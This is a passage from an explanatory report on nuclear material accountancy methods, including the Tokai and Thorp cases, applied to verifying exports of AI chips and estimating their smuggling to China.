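Here σ_S is the sender's standard deviation and σ_R is the receiver's. If they are 0.03 and 0.04 kg, σ_D is 0.05 kg. The 70-gram difference is therefore 1.4 standard deviations, which is below the usual alarm threshold of 1.645.

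A systematic error too small to notice in one container can add up to a large difference between the sender's and receiver's records over a long series of consignments. Suppose the receiver's scale always reads 20 grams low. The table shows how this error accumulates.

| Consignments | Difference due to the bias (kg) | Standard deviation from random error (kg) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.4 |
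| 17 | 0.34 | 0.21 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 4 |
| 400 | 8.0 | 1.0 | 8 |

After 17 consignments, the running total has about an even chance of being over the alarm line. After 400, a whole significant quantity is missing on paper. (The figures are illustrative.)

A driver who removed 20 grams from every container would produce the same figures. The two parties could allow for a shared bias of about 20 grams when they calculate the uncertainty. But the standard deviation after 400 consignments would then be 8.1 kg, so a difference of 8 kg would no longer cause an alarm, even if it came from theft. Both parties could find the bias by measuring a sample whose plutonium content another laboratory had certified.

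The receiving plant adjusts its books to its own measurement, so any difference from the shipper's figure does not appear in its MUF. Someone has to keep a separate running total of these differences. Tracking them can be worthwhile. According to Lyman, the first sign of the leak at Thorp was an odd shipper-receiver difference.

### The 206 kilograms at Tokai

Tokai has a reprocessing plant as well as the fuel plant where powder collected in the glove boxes. In January 2003 the Japanese government disclosed that, since 1977, the reprocessing plant had measured 206 kg less plutonium than the power stations had reported sending. According to Dawn, the plant had extracted 6,890 kg in that time. The gap was nearly 3 percent of the total, or about 25 significant quantities.

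The power stations had used computer codes to calculate how much plutonium their reactors should have produced in the fuel, rather than measuring what they sent. Workers at Tokai first measured the plutonium after cutting up and dissolving the fuel. In April 2003 the science ministry (MEXT) reduced the difference to 59 kg. Its report, *核燃料サイクル開発機構 東海再処理施設における計量管理の改善状況* (2003), explains the other 147 kg as follows.

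| Entry | Plutonium (kg) |
|---|---|
| Difference disclosed in January | 206 |
| Stuck to pieces of the fuel's metal cladding | −12 |
| Decayed before the plant measured it | −29 |
| Went to the waste tanks without passing through the measuring tank | −106 |
| **Remaining difference** | **59** |

The operator measured the plutonium on the cladding with a neutron detector developed with Los Alamos. The operator had allowed for decay since 1994, but not before. The largest item came from filters that caught undissolved specks of fuel, like those that caused errors in the accounts at Karlsruhe. When workers washed the filters, some of the specks went straight to the waste tanks. Investigators found 94 kg of plutonium in the tanks and 17 kg in waste already turned into glass. About 4 kg of this had passed through the measuring tank in the normal way.

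The Japan Times' *Tokai plutonium removal figures revised* (2003) reports that the ministry blamed a computational error. This was at best a partial explanation, because most of the plutonium the ministry traced was in waste that nobody had measured properly. That plutonium had never entered the plant's books, so the plant's own MUF could not have shown that it was missing. Comparing the plant's records with the power stations' figures revealed the gap, even though those figures were only calculations.

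The IAEA had its own evidence from random samples of the waste. UN News' *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms* describes a 1996 agreement to take the samples, which by 1998 had shown that the operator's declarations were wrong. The agency said in 2003 that it was still confident nobody had diverted any material. The ministry conceded that the correction had taken too long.

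Lyman doubted that anyone could know the revised figures so precisely, because plutonium in cladding and liquid waste is hard to measure and the amount of decay depends on the fuel's original mix of isotopes. His objection is fair, since the ministry's report gives no margin of error for any of the three corrections. A standard deviation of just 10 percent on the 106 kg alone would be 11 kg, more than a significant quantity.

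The ministry considered the remaining 59 kg, about 0.9 percent of the plutonium processed, reasonable given the measurement and calculation errors. If, for example, the reactor codes had a shared systematic error with a standard deviation of 1 percent, or about 70 kg, a difference of 59 kg would be unremarkable. But by the 3.29-sigma rule, inspectors could reliably detect only a loss of about 230 kg or more. The accounts were therefore consistent both with no theft and with the theft of enough plutonium for several bombs. Evidence that none had been diverted had to come mainly from the cameras, seals and inspections, which the ministry also cited.

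### When two countries record the same trade

Customs records provide a rough equivalent of the shipper-receiver difference for whole countries. If one country records exports of servers to another, the other should record matching imports. Economists call these paired records mirror trade statistics and use the gaps between them to look for smuggling and tax evasion.

Most gaps between export and import records have ordinary causes. Exporters usually report the value of the goods alone, while importers add freight and insurance. Goods that leave in December may arrive in January and be counted in the next year's imports. Importing countries generally record where a product was made, so a Taiwanese server that arrives through Singapore may count as an import from Taiwan, even though Singapore recorded the export. Officials in the two countries may also classify the same equipment differently.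 The table reconciles an invented pair of records.

| Entry | $ million |
|---|---|
| Server exports to country B, as country A records them | 1,000 |
| Plus freight and insurance | 10 |
| Minus goods in transit at the end of the year | −60 |
| Minus servers that B attributes to the country that made them | −80 |
| Minus servers that B classifies as computer parts | −30 |
| Expected imports | 840 |
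| Imports from A, as B records them | 825 |
| **Unexplained** | **15** |

If each of the four adjustments had an independent standard deviation of 10 percent, the expected figure would be uncertain by about $10 million, and a gap of $15 million would not be suspicious. Analysts could reliably detect only shortfalls of about $35 million or more, equivalent to nearly 800 chips at $45,000 each.

Even that conversion from dollars to chips is doubtful. International customs codes do not separate servers that contain AI accelerators from those that don't, and published trade figures often give only a value. This matters for large imports such as those of Megaspeed, a Singapore company under US investigation. Thairath Online's *Who is Megaspeed?* (2025), summarising a Bloomberg investigation, uses Malaysian and Indonesian customs data to put the total at about 136,000 Nvidia chips worth at least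 $4.6 billion, or about $34,000 per chip.

One month's imports cost much more per chip. Malaysian records for November 2025 list at least 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, worth about $787 million, or $45,000 each (Stanciuc, 2026, *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*). An analyst who knew only the $4.6 billion and assumed this price would estimate 102,500 chips, about 33,500 too few.

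Re-export causes a more basic problem, because mirror statistics can expose a false entry at one border but do not show where the goods went next. Fortune's *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments* (2025) describes servers that went from Singapore to Malaysia. A Singaporean minister said the authorities did not know whether the servers had stayed there. If both countries recorded the shipment correctly, their figures would agree, even if a smuggler then sent the servers on to China under a false description.

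### Megaspeed's missing 50,000

Records for a single company avoid some of these difficulties. Bloomberg compared Megaspeed's imports from its founding in 2023 to November 2025 with what Nvidia's staff had catalogued at Megaspeed's sites. The staff had recorded servers and racks equivalent to about 86,000 chips, which was about 50,000, or 37 percent, fewer than Megaspeed had imported.

Counting mistakes cannot explain a gap that large, because counting 136,000 chips would miss about 136 at the 0.1 percent miss rate assumed earlier. But the two figures may cover different dates. If Nvidia completed its catalogue before November's 17,544 chips arrived, the gap falls to about 32,500. Some of those remaining chips could have been in warehouses Nvidia had not yet visited.

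Nvidia gave this second explanation. It told Bloomberg in mid-November 2025 that everything was where it should be, and in December that it had checked more warehouses and found the missing hardware there. It did not say how many chips those warehouses held. Stanciuc adds that Nvidia had told US officials about visits to eight data centre operators, and that two of those operators said they had no Megaspeed hardware. Nvidia declined to comment on that.

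Megaspeed denies any wrongdoing. China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026) quotes a December 2025 statement in which the company said that US officials, a Malaysian ministry and Nvidia had all inspected its sites over six months and that there was "no evidence" of illicit transfers. Constantin's *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in August 2025* (2026) reports that the company repeated its denial in November 2026. Bloomberg's original investigation found no clear evidence that chips had gone to China. Megaspeed rents computing power to Chinese customers, which US rules allow if the chips stay abroad.

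The US government has not cleared Megaspeed. In a joint statement on 16 November 2026, the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) said that agents had checked Megaspeed in June 2025 and that a criminal investigation was under way. The statement contains no chip counts, but it says that Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025, five months before the GB300 chips reached Malaysia.

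A ban by Nvidia may not stop deliveries, because server makers buy the chips and sell complete machines. Nvidia relies on those firms to identify the final buyer. Bloomberg found that Nvidia had given US officials a figure for its partners' chip sales to Megaspeed that was 50,000 too low. These may be the same 50,000 chips that were missing from the catalogue, so adding the two gaps together could count them twice.

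Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed after it seemed unwilling to let staff inspect some boxed equipment, according to IANS's *Nvidia halted Megaspeed sales after chip checks* (2026). His written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), says that he did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips and that Nvidia is still investigating. Counting the boxed chips and recording their serial numbers would have given investigators much stronger evidence than his belief.

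Better evidence of diversion has come from a single serial number. Stan (2026), in *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site*, reports that Bloomberg found the number in loan documents that a Chinese company, Shanghai Shuoyao, had filed in November. The company had pledged a rack of 72 GB300 chips at a Shanghai data centre linked to Megaspeed's founder. Exporting such chips to China requires a US licence. A public warranty database listed Gigabyte, a Taiwanese server company, as the rack's maker. Shuoyao describes its ties to Megaspeed as ordinary commercial cooperation, and it is unclear how the rack reached China. The serial number is strong evidence that restricted chips got there, but it does not establish that Megaspeed sent them, and 72 chips are a tiny part of a gap of 50,000.

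### Estimating the total that smugglers moved

Huang told the senators that he believes smugglers are moving computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). *Diversion and resale* (2026), published in April by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure is about a third of all the AI computing power in China. It excludes chips in other countries that Chinese companies rent.

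Epoch AI estimated this figure in two ways. The first starts with chips diverted from the legal supply chain. Indictments and press investigations contain allegations about some 157,000 chips, equivalent to 282,000 H100s. Epoch AI lowers this number because some allegations may be false, then raises it to account for undiscovered diversions. The second way is to multiply the number of sellers inside China by the number of chips each sells in a year. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 sellers and about 200 to 12,000 chips per seller. It then raises the result to account for buyers who bypass the sellers.

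Because none of these inputs is known precisely, Epoch AI uses a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks a random value for each input from its plausible range, calculates the total, and repeats the process many times. The spread of the totals gives the range for the estimate.

The most important unknown is the share of diversions that are discovered. Epoch AI's middle assumption is 25 percent, with a range of 10 to 80 percent, though one of its notes gives the upper limit as 60. If investigators had correctly identified 100,000 diverted chips, the true total would be 125,000 at a discovery rate of 80 percent and a million at 10 percent.

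The diversion route gives a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents and the resale route 700,000. Epoch AI averages the simulated results of the two, with more weight on diversion. Averaging narrows the range, but the narrower range is justified only if the errors of the two routes are largely independent. Some of the same chips probably appear in both sets of evidence, and both depend heavily on journalists, so the real uncertainty is probably wider than the published range.

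Two earlier estimates, by the Center for a New American Security and the newsletter ChinaTalk, overlap with Epoch AI's. They add little independent support, because ChinaTalk started from the centre's figure and Epoch AI based much of its resale model on the centre's work.

Megaspeed's supposed 50,000 chips account for 39 percent of the computing power in the alleged diversions, and the case against the Super Micro employees accounts for another 50 percent. Epoch AI allows for the possibility that none of Megaspeed's chips were diverted. Even so, its total is not evidence that they were, because the suspicion about Megaspeed is one of the inputs to that total.

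### Which chip records could provide a real test?

A true shipper-receiver test requires two parties to record the same consignment independently and in the same unit. Few of the records that investigators now use for chips meet this standard. The comparison of Megaspeed's imports with its stock is closer to an incomplete material balance, because it has no reliable entries for onward shipments or warehouses.

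| Sender's record | Receiver's record | Unit | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory maker's deliveries | Packaging firm's receipts | Memory stack | A true test, by count |
| Server maker's packing list | Buyer's scan on arrival | Serial number of each module | A true test, for each chip |
| Data centre's returns | Repair firm's receipts | Serial number of each module | A true test, for each chip |
| Data centre's scrap list | Recycler's receipts | Serial numbers of board and processor | A true test, if an inspector sees the chips |
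| Suppliers' total sales to a customer | Customs records of its imports | Chips or dollars | A reason to investigate |
| One country's exports | Another country's imports | Usually dollars | Background information |

The handover from the server maker to the buyer is probably the best place to start, because it covers every new machine and both companies already keep records for billing and warranties. The buyer should scan the modules and send the list to the chip register before seeing the packing list, so that the two records are independent. The register could then match the serial numbers and flag any modules that have not arrived within, say, 30 days.

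The scan has to include the modules inside each server. Suppose a maker ships 10,000 servers that should hold eight accelerators each, and somebody removes one accelerator from each of 100 servers. If both sides record only the servers, their lists will match although 100 chips are missing. Opening every server would be slow, but the buyer could have each one report its modules electronically when it first starts up, and physically check a sample.

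Matching lists are weak evidence if the sender and receiver are working together. An honest buyer will complain about a shortfall because it wants every chip it paid for, but a front company will sign for whatever the smuggler needs. An inspector or customs officer should therefore scan deliveries to new or unusually large customers. Even a perfect handover record doesn't show what the buyer later does with the chips.

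A register of handovers would tell investigators where to begin. Gigabyte at first declined to say who had bought the rack that turned up in Shanghai. Deccan Chronicle's *Taiwan's Gigabyte Probes Reports About Nvidia Server Found in China* (2026) reports that the company was checking whether it had shipped the rack to a Malaysian client in 2025. With a register, investigators could have looked up the serial number and gone straight to the last company that had signed for the rack.

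## How is a declared stock checked against what is there?

An operator can make a balance close by falsifying records, so inspectors have to compare the declared stock with what is there. They examine a random sample because they rarely have time to examine everything.

### Correcting a balance for false entries

The IAEA's 1982 statistical manual gives the example of a plant that starts with 1,000 units of material, receives 500 and ships 800. It should have 700 left, but someone has removed 100. If the operator records the true stock of 600, the loss appears as material unaccounted for (MUF) of 100, and the diverter has to hope it passes for measurement error. If the operator records 700, the MUF is zero, and only an independent measurement can reveal the loss.

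Inspectors sum up their independent measurements in the D statistic, or difference statistic. They sort the material into strata, which are groups of similar items, and remeasure a sample from each. They then scale up the average difference to the whole stratum:

D = sum over all strata of ± N × average of (operator's value − inspectors' value)

N is the number of items in the stratum. The sign is plus for opening stock and receipts and minus for shipments and closing stock, as in the balance equation. MUF − D is therefore the balance that the inspectors' own measurements would give. The table shows three ways to record the same theft, assuming perfect measurements of every item.

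| What the operator records | MUF | D | MUF − D |
|---|---|---|---|
| The true stock of 600 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| A stock of 700 | 0 | −100 | 100 |
| A stock of 630, with shipments overstated by 20 | 50 | −50 | 100 |

MUF − D is 100 in every case, but inspectors can detect the false shipment in the last row only if they measure shipments before departure.

This protection makes the balance less sensitive when the inspectors' instruments are worse than the operator's. For a plant that makes mixed plutonium and uranium fuel, the manual's figures give standard deviations of 3.3 kg for MUF, 5.2 kg for D and 4.6 kg for MUF − D. The subtraction removes the operator's systematic errors but adds those of the inspectors. By the 3.29-sigma rule, the smallest loss inspectors could reliably detect rises from 11 kg with MUF to 15 kg with MUF − D.

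### Why falsification makes D less certain

Those standard deviations are for a store where nobody has falsified anything. Suppose a store has 360 containers with 0.375 kg of plutonium in each, and a diverter takes 8 kg. If the diverter takes 22 grams from every container, any sample of 48 will show the same shortfall, apart from measurement error. If the diverter nearly empties 22 containers instead, a sample of 48 will include about three of them on average, but it could include none or six. This variation alone gives D a standard deviation of about 4.2 kg.

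*Notes on the MUF-D statistic*, from Los Alamos National Laboratory, warns that falsification can also make the distribution far from normal. Planners who ignore both effects can greatly overestimate their chance of detecting a loss.

Inspectors could also test D and MUF separately, accepting the operator's data if D shows no significant difference and then testing the MUF. Avenhaus (1981) analysed this procedure in *Nuclear Material Accountancy and Data verification (The MUF-D-Problem)*. But a diverter can hide part of the loss in D and part in MUF, keeping both below their alarm lines. According to the IAEA manual, a single test on MUF − D has a higher detection probability. *Use of (D, MUF) and maximum-likelihood methods for detecting falsification and diversion* found that a likelihood-ratio test also outperforms the separate tests when a diverter hides losses in both D and MUF.

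MUF − D gives D full weight, even when the inspectors' instruments are poor. At the mixed-fuel plant, MUF − 0.31D would have a standard deviation of only 2.8 kg, because it weights the two parties' measurements by their accuracy. But if the diverter hid an 8 kg loss entirely with false entries, this statistic would average only 2.5 kg. MUF − D is therefore the safer choice for a single period. Avenhaus and Leitner found that a combination with weights based on the variances is better over several periods.

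### Three kinds of defect

The IAEA defines a defect as a significant difference between an item's declared and actual contents. In a gross defect, all or most of the material is missing. In a partial defect, some fraction is still there, and in a bias defect, only a small fraction is missing.

Inspectors can find gross defects with crude tests. The manual suggests tipping a container to feel whether its weight is about right. Smaller defects need better instruments, but a diverter who takes less from each item has to tamper with more items, so inspectors can measure fewer of them. In one example, a plant has 12,000 containers with 20 kg of uranium each, and inspectors want a 95 percent chance of detecting a loss of 1,500 kg. They need 470 quick checks in case the diverter emptied 75 containers, but only 96 careful measurements in case the diverter took a fifth of the uranium from each of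 375 containers.

For chips, the kind of defect depends on the unit being counted. A server missing one of its eight modules is a partial defect in a list of servers, but the missing module is a gross defect in a list of modules, where it is much easier to notice. Bias defects have no close equivalent because nobody can remove 2 percent of a chip.

### How many chips to check

Suppose inspectors pick n of N listed chips at random, and d of the N are missing. Each missing chip has a chance of n/N of being picked, so the chance that all d escape is about (1 − n/N)^d. Setting this equal to β, the accepted chance of missing them all, gives the IAEA's formula:

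n = N × (1 − β^(1/d))

The table applies it to 100,000 chips. The IAEA commonly plans for detection probabilities of 20, 50 or 90 percent.

| Chips missing | Checks for 20% | For 50% | For 90% | For 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 23 | 70 | 230 | 300 |
| 100 | 223 | 691 | 2,277 | 2,952 |
| 10 | 2,207 | 6,697 | 20,568 | 25,887 |

If only a small share of the chips is missing, the number of checks needed for 95 percent detection is roughly three divided by that share. Detecting a loss of 1 percent therefore takes about 300 checks, while detecting the loss of ten chips from a very large stock takes far more.

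The sample also gives a rough estimate of the loss. If three of 300 chips sampled from a declared stock of 100,000 are missing, scaling up gives 1,000 missing in the whole stock, but the true number could plausibly be from about 200 to 2,900.

Burr (2016) notes that the IAEA has historically passed a sample only if it contains no defects. To apply this rule to chips, inspectors would need to search a second time before counting a missing chip as a defect. Otherwise, at the 0.1 percent miss rate assumed earlier, an honest site would fail 26 percent of the time, because inspectors making 300 checks would miss at least one chip that often.

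The operator must submit the list before learning which chips inspectors will ask to see. Some nuclear fuel plants file "mailbox" declarations of their operating data in near real time, and the IAEA checks these in random inspections at short notice. Inspectors should also pick some chips from the racks and look them up in the list, because a sample drawn from the list cannot include an undeclared chip.

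### Missing chips in the same rack or site

The table's figures hold wherever the missing chips are, provided that inspectors pick chips individually at random. A random sample of 300 chips would be spread over about 270 racks of 72 chips each. Checking every chip in four racks would be quicker, but it would give only a 4 percent chance of finding the loss if the missing chips came from 14 whole racks. Checking one random chip in each of 300 racks would give at least a 95 percent chance, whether the diverter emptied 14 racks or took one chip from each of 1,000 racks.

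Clustering by site is a bigger problem. Suppose the 100,000 chips are divided equally among 100 sites, and one site is empty. Inspectors who visit ten sites have a 10 percent chance of choosing the empty one, however many chips they check at each.

The IAEA manual's solution is to sample every stratum, using the same target loss and the same β for each. In an example with seven strata, the manual divides a 1,500 kg loss among them in three ways. The chance of missing the loss is between 4.3 and 4.9 percent each time, within the 5 percent limit. For the 100 sites, this would mean about three checks at each. The checks would take little time, but somebody would have to travel to every site or find a way to check remotely.

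### What counts as checking a chip

The sampling formula assumes that a check always exposes a missing chip. The IAEA separates the selection probability, the chance of picking a defective item, from the identification probability, the chance of recognising it as defective. If inspectors recognised only half of the dummies they examined, 300 checks would have a 78 percent chance of detecting at least one of 1,000 dummies, instead of 95 percent. About 600 checks would restore the 95 percent chance, but no number of checks would help if every dummy passed the test.

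| Check | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Read the label | An object with the right number is there | Whether it is a real chip, or works |
| Open the server | It holds the right number of modules, and they look right | Whether they work, or which processors they contain |
| Ask the chip to sign a message | A working chip with a genuine key replied | Whether that chip is the one in front of the inspector, or runs at full speed |
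| Run a test computation | Hardware of the expected speed did the work | Which chips did it, or where they are |

A signature and a test computation make a stronger check together than either does alone. An inspector could disconnect a rack from outside networks, give every chip a different fresh problem at the same moment, and require a signed answer from each within a time limit. A chip in another country could not then supply answers, and one real chip would struggle to do the work of several in time.

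All this depends on trusting the chip maker's keys. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists untrusted suppliers among the severe security challenges for features built into chips, and warns that insecure chips may need to be replaced.

Avellar and Grunewald suggest using serial numbers to screen chips and signatures from powered-on chips to confirm them. This saves time, but the signature checks need their own sample size. If inspectors read 300 labels and checked signatures from only 30 of those chips, they would have a 26 percent chance of finding 1,000 well-made replicas.

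### Visits, video and remote checks

Avellar and Grunewald's 2026 study compares methods that the US government could introduce within about a year to check exported chips. It gives a dollar cost only for timed replies, which use signal delay to check a chip's location.

| Method | Effectiveness rating | Access needed | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visit to the site | High | Full | High, mostly labour | Staged replicas |
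| Fixed cameras | Medium | Mainly for installation | Lower than a visit | Synthetic video |
| Video walkthrough directed by an auditor | Medium | Limited | Lower than a visit | Staging or synthetic video |
| Random requests to return a chip | High | Limited | No travel, but secure storage and trained staff | Replicas and swapped serial numbers |
| Timed, signed replies | High | None | Under $1 million for firmware, then $2.5–12.5 million a year | No information on chips that are offline |

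The ratings are the researchers' judgements, and nobody has tested them against a real attempt to cheat. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an earlier paper from Grunewald's institute, IAPS, gave a lower cost for timed replies, at less than $1 million to set up and run a software-only version for several years.

In a directed walkthrough, an employee carries a camera through the data centre while the auditor decides where to go and which racks to open. The auditor can ask the employee to hold up a code, which makes it harder to substitute a recording or an AI-generated video. For fixed cameras, Avellar and Grunewald recommend placing each one in view of another and giving each a cryptographic certificate that lets auditors tell which device produced the footage. They also suggest laser scanners, which nuclear inspectors use to detect movement around guarded items.

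A visit is harder to fake, and it can be useful even without a good register. If a building is too small to hold the chips declared there, an inspector can tell that something is wrong without knowing their serial numbers.

In a random return, the owner has 24 to 48 hours to send a randomly chosen chip to a nearby US embassy or similar office. This is good evidence that the chip was in the country, but not that it was in the right building. Avellar and Grunewald expect little disruption, because data centres already replace faulty chips. They cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips in which about 0.45 percent needed replacing each year. At that rate, a fleet of 100,000 would need about 450 replacements a year. A sample of 300 returns would increase the number of removals by two thirds, and a sample of 2,952 would add more than six times the usual number, so returns are better suited to a few spot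 checks than to a full sample.

Avellar and Grunewald recommend using timed replies as continuous monitoring, video for periodic confirmation, and visits for high-risk exports or anomalies. This combination would also make sampling much cheaper. Suppose 90,000 of the 100,000 chips reply correctly and 10,000 are silent. If the signatures and timing are sound, any missing chips must be among the silent ones. Inspectors would then need to examine only 30 silent chips, instead of 300 from the whole stock, for a 95 percent chance of detecting 1,000 missing. To detect 100 missing, they would need 296 checks instead of 2,952. (The split between replying and silent chips is illustrative.)

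## How often should a balance be closed?

A stock check shows only what is there that day. Anything that leaves the next morning goes undiscovered until the next count or measurement, so an agreement also has to limit the time between checks.

The IAEA's timeliness goal for each material reflects how quickly a state could make a bomb from it. The goal is one month for separated plutonium and, according to Lyman, for highly enriched uranium. Inspectors have three months if the material is still in spent fuel. Two spent fuel assemblies from a typical power reactor contain about one significant quantity. For low-enriched or natural uranium containing 75 kg of uranium-235, inspectors have a year. Euratom also has a one-month goal for plutonium.

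Yearly inventories are too infrequent for a one-month goal, but much more frequent inventories of the usual kind are impractical because the shutdown, clean-out and measurements take about a week at a large plant. Miller calculated that weekly inventories would reveal a sudden loss of 8 kg, but they would leave the plant no time to operate. When Thorp stood idle in 2005, the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International put the lost revenue at £1 million a day.

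### Taking stock while the plant runs

In near-real-time accountancy (NRTA), staff close the balance daily, weekly or monthly with the material still in the process. They choose a cut-off time and record what has come in, what has gone out and what each tank holds at that moment. The balance equation is the same as before. The closing stock is the hardest term to determine, because some of the material is moving and some is inside equipment where no instrument can measure it.

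Gupta (1983), in *Overview Report of the International Workshop on the Near-Real-Time Accountancy Measure*, describes a model plant that reprocesses 1,000 tonnes of spent fuel containing 10 tonnes of plutonium each year. About 555 kg of plutonium would be in the process at any time, with some 525 kg of it in about 25 tanks, where staff can measure the volume and analyse a sample. The other 30 kg would be in pipes and equipment, such as the evaporator and the pulse columns (tall vessels in which a solvent extracts the plutonium). The workshop assumed that these 30 kg stayed constant or varied by up to 10 percent.

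If that assumption fails, staff need a model to estimate what is in the equipment. The simplest model in the report assumes that the plutonium concentration varies exponentially along the column. When the researchers increased the flows and concentrations in their column models by 10 percent, the estimated contents changed roughly in proportion. An error in a flow reading would therefore cause a similar error in the estimated contents.

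Laboratory work also limits how often a balance can be closed. The workshop wanted results within the 8 to 24 hours that a solution typically spends in a tank, so that inspectors could check the solution while it was still there. Euratom needed up to 48 hours to get results at Sellafield, even with a laboratory on the site, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Euratom opens UK laboratory*.

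At Thorp, part of the Sellafield site, analyses of plutonium concentration were too infrequent to close a full balance even once a week. Burr and colleagues explain that staff instead closed "pseudo-balances" roughly every day. Gauges measured the volume and density of the solution, and an empirical formula converted the density into a plutonium concentration. This method is good for detecting missing liquid but is a weaker check on plutonium, especially near the start of the process, where the solution contains about a hundred times as much uranium as plutonium.

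In 2009, Ehinger and Johnson described a plan for inspectors at Rokkasho to verify the stock in the process about every ten days. The automatic sampling system could not draw enough samples at once for a single monthly check, so inspectors would make three smaller checks a month. They scheduled the cut-off for a time when most of the plutonium would be in tanks that they could verify. The operator built scale models of its columns and evaporator to develop formulas for their contents.

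Japan's older Tokai plant had used the method since 1991, but its operator lacked reliable figures for measurement errors, and the results needed regular interpretation. According to *25 years of NRTA as an IAEA Safeguards tool*, by Richet, Norman and colleagues, the IAEA introduced the method at Japanese plutonium fuel plants in the mid-1990s.

### What a shorter interval achieves

We can use Gupta's model plant to estimate the benefit. Suppose it runs 200 days a year and processes 50 kg of plutonium a day. The workshop assumed random and systematic errors of 1 percent each for the input and the tanks, and 0.3 percent each for the product. The table gives the smallest sudden loss that inspectors would detect with 95 percent probability if they tested each balance separately and accepted a 5 percent chance of a false alarm each year.

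| Balance closed | Equipment contents constant | Equipment contents change by about 3 kg between balances |
|---|---|---|
| Once a year, after a clean-out | 344 kg | Not applicable |
| Every 20 working days | 46 kg | 47 kg |
| Every 5 working days | 15 kg | 21 kg |
| Every working day | 8.5 kg | 18 kg |

(The calculation is illustrative. It assumes equally full tanks, treats the balances as independent and leaves out waste.)

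Most of the improvement comes from moving from one balance a year to ten. Moving from weekly to daily balances helps much less if the contents of the equipment fluctuate, because every balance includes the uncertainty in those contents, no matter how little plutonium has passed through since the last one.

Frequent balances also help staff locate a loss. In *Dynamic Materials Accounting Systems*, Smith, Stirpe and Shipley (1980) proposed dividing a plant into small accounting areas and closing each one every eight-hour shift. An alarm would then point to one part of the process and one shift. More frequent balances also improve the error estimates. Staff would know the scatter of the results to within about 5 percent after 200 daily balances, but only to within about 22 percent after ten yearly ones.

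None of this solves the problem of slow losses. If a thief took a little every day, a test on the year's total would still need a loss of about 344 kg to detect the theft, because the input measurement's systematic error is the same in every balance. The inspection games showed that subdividing a balance does not raise the detection probability that inspectors can guarantee. Jones, in *Near Real Time Materials Accountancy at BNFL*, claimed "much greater control" of slow losses and biases. Staff can see a steady drift sooner and recalibrate their instruments, but until they find the cause, the drift could be a bias or a theft. Smith and colleagues claim only that a thief forced to take small amounts must steal many times and risks being caught by guards or cameras each time.

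### The leak at Thorp

Thorp, the Thermal Oxide Reprocessing Plant, dissolved spent fuel in nitric acid. A centrifuge removed the remaining solids, and the solution flowed into one of two accountancy tanks, where the plant first measured how much uranium and plutonium it had received. The tanks hung from the ceiling of a sealed concrete cell so that staff could weigh them. The cell was too radioactive for anyone to enter.

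According to Nuclear Engineering International's account of the operator's inquiry, the builders never fitted the blocks that should have stopped the tanks from swaying. The tanks moved whenever machinery stirred their contents, and after 11 years and about 800,000 cycles, a feed pipe cracked. The leak may have begun in July 2004 and became much worse on 15 January 2005. The percentages in the table are shipper-receiver differences for three processing campaigns, and the normal limit was 0.45 percent.

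| Date | Evidence | Response |
|---|---|---|
| August 2004 | A difference of 0.59 percent for the first campaign | Staff did not consider it significant |
| 28 August 2004 | 50 grams of uranium per litre in a sample from the cell's sump | A computer link was down, and nobody entered the faxed result until the discovery of the leak |
| November 2004 | 9 grams per litre in a neighbouring sump | No recorded action |
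| 15 January 2005 | The sump level rose 8 cm and the cell warmed by 3°C | The level gauge returned to normal and later proved to be stuck; operators did not usually monitor the temperature |
| February 2005 | 61 grams per litre in the neighbouring sump | No recorded action |
| 17 March 2005 | A difference of 3 percent for the second campaign | Staff suspected a calculation error, and work continued |
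| 13–14 April 2005 | Differences of 3.9 and 9 percent in the final results for the other two campaigns | Staff looked up the old sump samples and asked for a camera inspection that weekend |
| 19–20 April 2005 | The camera showed a pool of solution | The plant had shut down on 19 April, after managers postponed the inspection |

About 83 cubic metres of solution had escaped. Lyman reports that it contained an estimated 19 tonnes of uranium and 190 kg of plutonium, while Engineering X's *Towards a simpler and safer nuclear sector* gives 22 tonnes and 160 kg. Even the lower plutonium figure equals 20 significant quantities.

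The accountants gave the first warning that anyone followed up, but it came late because they completed their comparison only after each campaign. The second campaign began on 9 September 2004, and its result arrived on 17 March 2005. By then, any solution that leaked in the first days of the campaign had been missing for six months. Even then, everyone the inquiry interviewed had believed that such a large loss had to be a paperwork error.

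The daily balances probably missed the leak because of where it was. The solution escaped from a pipe that fed the accountancy tank, before anyone had measured it. A balance that starts with the contents of that tank leaves out whatever never reached it, so closing it every hour would not have revealed the leak. As at Tokai, the only earlier figures were the power stations' calculations, which is why the loss appeared as a shipper-receiver difference.

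### Was the system supposed to catch it?

The operator, British Nuclear Fuels (BNFL), praised its safeguards department for detecting the leak. According to Lyman, BNFL also said in its review that the accounting system was designed to provide overall balances, not to track material closer to real time. BNFL recommended a new tracking system that would promptly detect leaks or material going to the wrong place.

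Lyman found this statement baffling, because BNFL and Euratom officials had claimed in 2001 that near-real-time accountancy at Thorp was "fully operational". In February 2005, when the leak was already under way, BNFL had called the plant's statistical systems "the most advanced in the world". Lyman concluded that the 2001 claim had been a bluff. He also criticised Euratom, which had access to the operator's accounts and process data and ran its own statistical tests, but apparently did no better at detecting the leak.

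Both of BNFL's statements could be true if the frequent balances covered only the part of the plant after the accountancy tanks. "Bluff" may therefore be too strong, but a claim that the system was fully operational should have mentioned such a large gap. Foulkes had written earlier, in *Production and Verification of Materials Measurement Data for Near Real Time Accountancy*, that BNFL had chosen the method for its own control of the plant, and had warned that how inspectors would verify the data had received less attention than the statistics.

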